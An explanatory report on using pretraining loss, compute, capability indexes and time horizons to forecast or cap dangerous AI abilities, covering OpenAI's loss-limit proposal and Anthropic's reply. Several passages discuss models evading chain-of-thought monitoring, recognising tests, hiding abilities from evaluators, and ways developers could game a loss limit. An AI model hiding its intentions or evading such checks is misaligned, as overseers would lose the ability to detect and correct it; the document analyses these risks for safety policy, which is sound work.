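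Small differences in loss are also hard to translate into concrete abilities. When the loss falls from 0.80 to 0.76, the typical probability of each correct token rises by only 4%. Over a program of 1,000 tokens, these gains multiply, and the better model gives the actual program a probability e^40 times higher, or about 2 × 10^17. We can't tell from either figure whether the model can now prove a theorem that it couldn't prove before.

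A more modest method would use loss to forecast a model's score on the index, then convert that into a benchmark score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of forecasting AI agents' benchmark scores. Some predicted the score directly from inputs such as compute or release date, while others first forecast a general measure of ability and then converted it. The formula behind the ECI could do this conversion, because it gives the probability of success on any question whose difficulty is known.

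An error in a model's predicted ability can produce a large error in its predicted success rate. With a = 1, if the predicted ability is off by one unit, a predicted success rate of 50% could correspond to a true rate anywhere from 27% to 73%. The method also requires an estimate of the question's difficulty, which researchers can obtain only after some model has begun to answer similar questions. It could therefore help forecast when models will get good at something they now do badly, such as a cybersecurity test on which the best model solves 10% of the problems. It can't forecast an ability that no model has shown at all, because researchers have no difficulty estimate to put into the formula. Yudkowsky's objection concerns this case, and no published method handles it.

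Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 differs from the other milestones because he gave it in advance. It is also a long extrapolation, to a loss about 0.07 below that of OpenAI's newest model. The prediction of "important new abilities" is too broad to be proved wrong. To test whether loss can forecast a specific ability, OpenAI would have to say now which tasks it expects a model with a loss of 0.69 to solve, at what success rate, and after how much post-training.

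## Can aggregate loss forecast or limit dangerous capabilities?

A company deciding whether to train or release a model needs to know more than its loss. Some AI companies publish safety frameworks that name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators can test for this ability by having two groups of novices work through a simulation of the main steps, one with the model and one without, and comparing their success rates.

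A useful forecast would predict the result of such a test for a model that doesn't exist yet. It would name the ability and the scale or date at which to expect it, early enough for people to prepare safeguards. It would also specify the elicitation, meaning the effort put into drawing the ability out of the model. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low elicitation and for high elicitation, which uses better tools, prompts and software around the model. They predicted that by the start of 2026 ordinary agents would solve 54% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified and the best agents 87%. A forecast of danger should assume high elicitation, because an attacker may try harder than the evaluators did.

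The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that companies also justify releasing a model partly by giving an upper bound on the risk it poses. Loss is poorly suited to this. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability but not an upper one, because post-training can add so much.

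### Three inferences from the emergence reading

If scaling laws are effective laws, like the gas law, they might seem to imply that we can forecast aggregate progress, that dangerous abilities will therefore not surprise us, and that we should look for other large-scale variables more closely related to the danger.

The conclusion about aggregate progress holds for a fixed training recipe. Trends over time are less reliable because they also depend on when companies pay for large runs and how quickly recipes improve. Both Epoch AI's index and the loss trend that Cotra and Denain fitted have changed slope sharply.

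Dangerous abilities could still surprise us. An effective law covers only its own quantities, so a loss curve may not reveal a dangerous ability, just as a gas's pressure does not reveal that the gas is poisonous. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), who has seen more of OpenAI's data than any outsider, describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the researchers. He expects the next large fall in loss to bring new abilities but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and acknowledges that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

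Large falls in loss have often come with new abilities, so a forecast of another large fall is still a reason to test more widely, even if nobody knows what the tests will find. Flat loss doesn't justify less testing, because OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 while their loss barely changed.

Looking for variables closer to the danger is sound advice, but good ones may not exist, even if scaling laws are emergent regularities. Under Shalizi and Moore's test for large-scale variables, the present value of a danger measure should predict its future values, and further details about the models should add little to the prediction. Existing measures, such as METR's time horizons, only partly pass this test.

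### OpenAI's proposed loss limit

Even if companies can't use loss to identify a dangerous ability in advance, they could use it to decide when to stop and check. Pachocki proposed this in November 2026, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage. Pachocki starts from the claim that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on compression. Loss measures compression, so it could give companies a shared benchmark of general intelligence, whether people or AI systems do the research.

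He also expects companies to get worse at checking their models as the loss falls, partly because models will more often recognise when they are being tested or trained. He therefore proposes common limits based on loss and other measurements, with further limits to follow. Developers would commit not to cross the first limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

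One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, looking for signs of bad intentions. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely on this method less and less:

- Models' reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.
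- Models are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

The last reason suggests a better defence of the limit than the claim that loss measures general intelligence. Citing Pachocki's article, overfeed.news reports that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's loss. Loss is therefore closer to a measure of what a model can do without writing anything down. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, and much of o3's gain over GPT-4o depended on written reasoning, which overseers can read. A model with a lower loss can do more reasoning that overseers can't see. This defence weakens if models learn to hide their intentions in what they write.

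Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against dangerous uses of other AI, especially in cybersecurity, but he rejects racing ahead at all costs. He wants developers to face mandatory safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four problems that Pachocki himself raised. Companies' losses are hard to compare, loss is not tied to evaluations that anyone can act on, it doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think the comparison problem is manageable because a third party could build a shared test set. They think the missing tie to evaluations and the unknown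 minimum make it harder to decide when to slow down, but that companies should slow down now in any case.

Even on a shared test set, a limit on loss would need to correct for differences between tokenizers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. A limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic first, even if its models predicted the text no better. Measuring loss in bits per byte would avoid this.

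### Anthropic's reply

Replying to Pachocki, Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main concern is recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their successors) without human oversight. He thinks a limit based on loss has three drawbacks, described in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

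One drawback of limiting loss is that it doesn't reflect progress from reinforcement learning, so a limit can stop a less capable model and allow a more capable one. For example, a limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3 and probably GPT-5.2, which are both more capable.

Another problem with a limit on loss is that companies could easily evade it. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks that changes to training might raise a model's loss without making the model any weaker.

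The last is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. Reinforcement learning takes place in environments that pair tasks with automatic scoring, and a model can learn bad habits from badly designed ones. Anthropic has thousands of these environments and reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes that companies could also use the time under a limit to look for better training methods.

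Kaplan's objection to reinforcement learning also weakens the monitoring defence of Pachocki's limit. The limit would restrict ability that overseers can't see, but it would also encourage companies to use more reinforcement learning, which can give models something to hide. Companies already do a great deal of this training, so whether the limit would be harmful on balance depends on how much more of it they would do as a result, and no public evidence settles that.

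Kaplan would track three further quantities alongside loss:

- the finished model's overall ability, on an index such as the ECI;
- how well the model can evade monitoring;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside companies and verify these figures. The plan fits with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include speed limits of this kind, risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. Faisal also reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November.

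These measures track danger more directly than loss does, but they are harder to use as limits. A developer can predict a model's loss from small runs and stop before crossing a limit, but can measure how well a model evades monitoring only after training it. A model that is good at evasion may also be good at hiding that ability from the test.

### Raising the loss without losing ability

Ivanov illustrates the gaming problem with a model that never writes the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. Such a model could still be extremely capable, but if it gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, its loss becomes infinite as soon as one appears in the test, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

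Auditors would notice that trick, but a smaller version would still matter. Suppose a developer trains a model to give a probability of one in a million to a scattered 0.5% of the test's tokens. Each of these tokens then adds 13.8 to the total loss instead of, say, 0.8, and the average loss rises by 0.065. At the rate OpenAI's loss has fallen since February 2026, that would hide five months of progress.

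A developer could also multiply all of a model's raw scores by a large constant before turning them into probabilities. This makes the model overconfident and raises its loss, but its most likely token stays the same.

Auditors can undo simple changes like these by rescaling the scores or briefly retraining the model. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors also read the pretraining code and data, and try to draw out abilities the company has deliberately hidden. Changes that a company could make for ordinary reasons are harder to deal with. It might switch to a different tokenizer, train on data that worsens the loss in a way that is hard to reverse, or train the model to predict several tokens at once. If the limit uses a test on code, a company could also pretrain on less code and teach the rest in post-training. Auditors would then have to judge the company's intentions, which a numerical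 limit should make unnecessary.

Larsen and colleagues think that auditors would probably notice the worst gaming and that companies could then amend the standard. This is plausible when a few companies cooperate, but much less so if one of them sees a large advantage in getting ahead.

### How much would a limit slow progress?

Ivanov's study of open-weight models allows a rough estimate of how much a limit on loss could slow progress. Ability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the ability of the best open-weight models, so a limit that held loss constant could at most halve the pace of progress (95% interval, 0.35 to 0.75 of the current pace). A gain of 20 ECI points would take almost three years at the slower pace of 6.9 points a year, compared with a year and a half at the current 13.3.

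Ivanov notes that the figure may not hold under a loss limit, when models could improve only through post-training and extra computing at the time of use. Companies would move staff and chips into post-training, so ability at a fixed loss could rise faster than it did in the study. It could also rise more slowly if post-training runs out of gains without better base models. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that current base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build still smarter AIs without a lower loss. If they are right, a loss limit would do little to protect against the danger that worries Kaplan most.

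While the limit was in force, companies could also keep finding better data and designs without using them in a large run. Larsen and colleagues call this accumulated progress an overhang. If it raised effective compute 1.9-fold a year, as in the small-scale experiments of Patel and Han, then after a two-year limit a developer could train with 3.6 times the effective compute on the same hardware. With an exponent of 0.15, that would close about 17% of the gap between the loss and its floor in one step. Rivals could also steal the unused methods.

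Almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang, so overhangs are not a decisive objection. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained beforehand. They think the limit is weaker than other proposals but still worth adopting as it stands. They would like it much more if it also restricted the search for better pretraining methods.

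### Limits on training compute

Governments already use training compute, rather than loss, to decide which models need more oversight. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so a model with 290 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 5.8 trillion tokens.

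The threshold only creates a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change it. Under the Act's timetable, the duties began in August 2025, with the Commission's power to enforce them starting a year later.

One advantage of compute is that a developer knows it before training starts and can't easily disguise it. But it doesn't reflect improvements in the training recipe. If recipes become 1.9 times as efficient each year, about 1.5 × 10^24 operations in late 2026 would achieve as much as 10^25 did in late 2023, when negotiators settled on the threshold. The threshold therefore lets through stronger and stronger models unless someone lowers it.

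In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many of them far fewer, including models that advanced the state of the art. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that this surprised researchers and policy specialists. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, so most of these models may fall below it, depending on whether McCandlish included compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the law requires.

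| Aggregate | When the developer knows it | What it misses | How a company might evade a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better data, designs and training methods | Improve the recipe |
| Loss | Before training, approximately, from small runs | Post-training and tools | Raise the loss artificially, or move effort into post-training |
| Capability index | After post-training | Abilities outside the tests, and better elicitation later | Test with weak elicitation |

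In a personal comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Loss captures those gains when they improve pretraining. Compute is still useful for deciding which companies need watching, since it is the easiest of the three to check from outside.

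### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is the best-known attempt to track ability more directly than loss does. It is more relevant than loss to the danger of uncontrolled AI research, because AI research consists largely of long technical tasks. It also measures the whole product, including the effects of post-training.

The trend has been regular enough for forecasters to extrapolate, but it is not precise. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019, which implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and guessed 24 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon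 of about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative.

That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the old doubling rate, that range spans about two years of progress. The interval was wide because METR had few very long tasks and the newest models could already do most of the others. The measure loses precision as models become more capable, which makes it a poor trigger for a safety rule.

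A different problem concerns METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Fithian (October 2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks, using a flexible curve and item response theory, the method behind the ECI. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

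As an invented example, suppose task difficulty rises by 0.2 units as task length goes from 3 to 30 minutes, and by 2.0 units from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model family that gains 0.2 units of ability a month would take one month to go from 3 to 30 minutes, then ten months to reach 5 hours. A chart of its time horizon would show a burst followed by a slowdown, even though its ability grew steadily.

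Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did. The flat stretch mainly distorts the older part of the trend, since the best models have moved far beyond 30 minutes. That still matters because forecasters extend the line from that part. Fithian recommends reading horizons together with diagnostic plots, particularly as METR adds longer tasks.

METR has since extended its tests to include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

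These results suggest that a long horizon on tasks a computer can check does not imply equal ability on tasks that need judgement. Forecasting when AI could run its own research would require a separate trend for each kind of work, and the record for judgement tasks is still very short.

### Cyberattack, biology and AI research

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures dangerous abilities more directly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from around one in ten in early 2024. The length of cybersecurity tasks that models could finish without help was doubling roughly every eight months. Models also outperformed PhD-level experts at answering questions about how to fix failed biology and chemistry experiments. These figures are a year old, and current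 models are probably well beyond them.

A trend in cybersecurity tasks meets two of the requirements for a useful forecast of danger, because it concerns a specific ability and gives an approximate date. The biology result is harder to interpret, because a model that can answer questions about an experiment may not be able to help a novice carry one out. Only trials in which people do the work can measure that help, and they are too slow and expensive to produce enough results for a trend.

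For uncontrolled AI research, companies have begun to publish their own measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators examined the acceleration. Newsroom America describes their finding as a possible doubling of the speed of progress. The evaluators reported their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw it were very uncertain.

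Loss has weaknesses, but a developer can compute it in the same way for every model it has trained, and two companies have now published years of loss measurements. No direct measure of danger has a record as long, precise and easy to repeat.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

Some dangers are hard to measure because they are rare. A model may refuse every dangerous request in a test of a few thousand but comply with one once millions of people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates this risk directly.

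For each test query, we can estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour. Most queries have a tiny p, so the average is not very informative, and the risk depends mainly on the most dangerous query. If we convert each p to the score −ln(−ln p), the highest score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. We can fit a line to a small test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

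In the invented example below, a developer measures the first two rows, and the line gives the rest.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that one answer to it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 10,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% |

Because the score is a double logarithm, a straight line means each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor, here two-thirds. Jones and colleagues found that they could use such forecasts to predict several harmful behaviours, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and a model's attempts to gain power, for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested.

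The method is a better candidate than loss for an effective law of danger. Loss behaves regularly because it averages over many independent parts. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, shows that the largest values in big samples also behave regularly. Under broad conditions, the top of the distribution has one of a few standard shapes, whatever the rest looks like, so the forecast doesn't depend on the details of most queries.

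However, the extrapolation only covers further use of one finished model, so it can't predict what a larger successor will be able to do. It also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. An attacker searching for the worst query can find it much sooner than random sampling would, and a new way of tricking the model may lie outside the test distribution.
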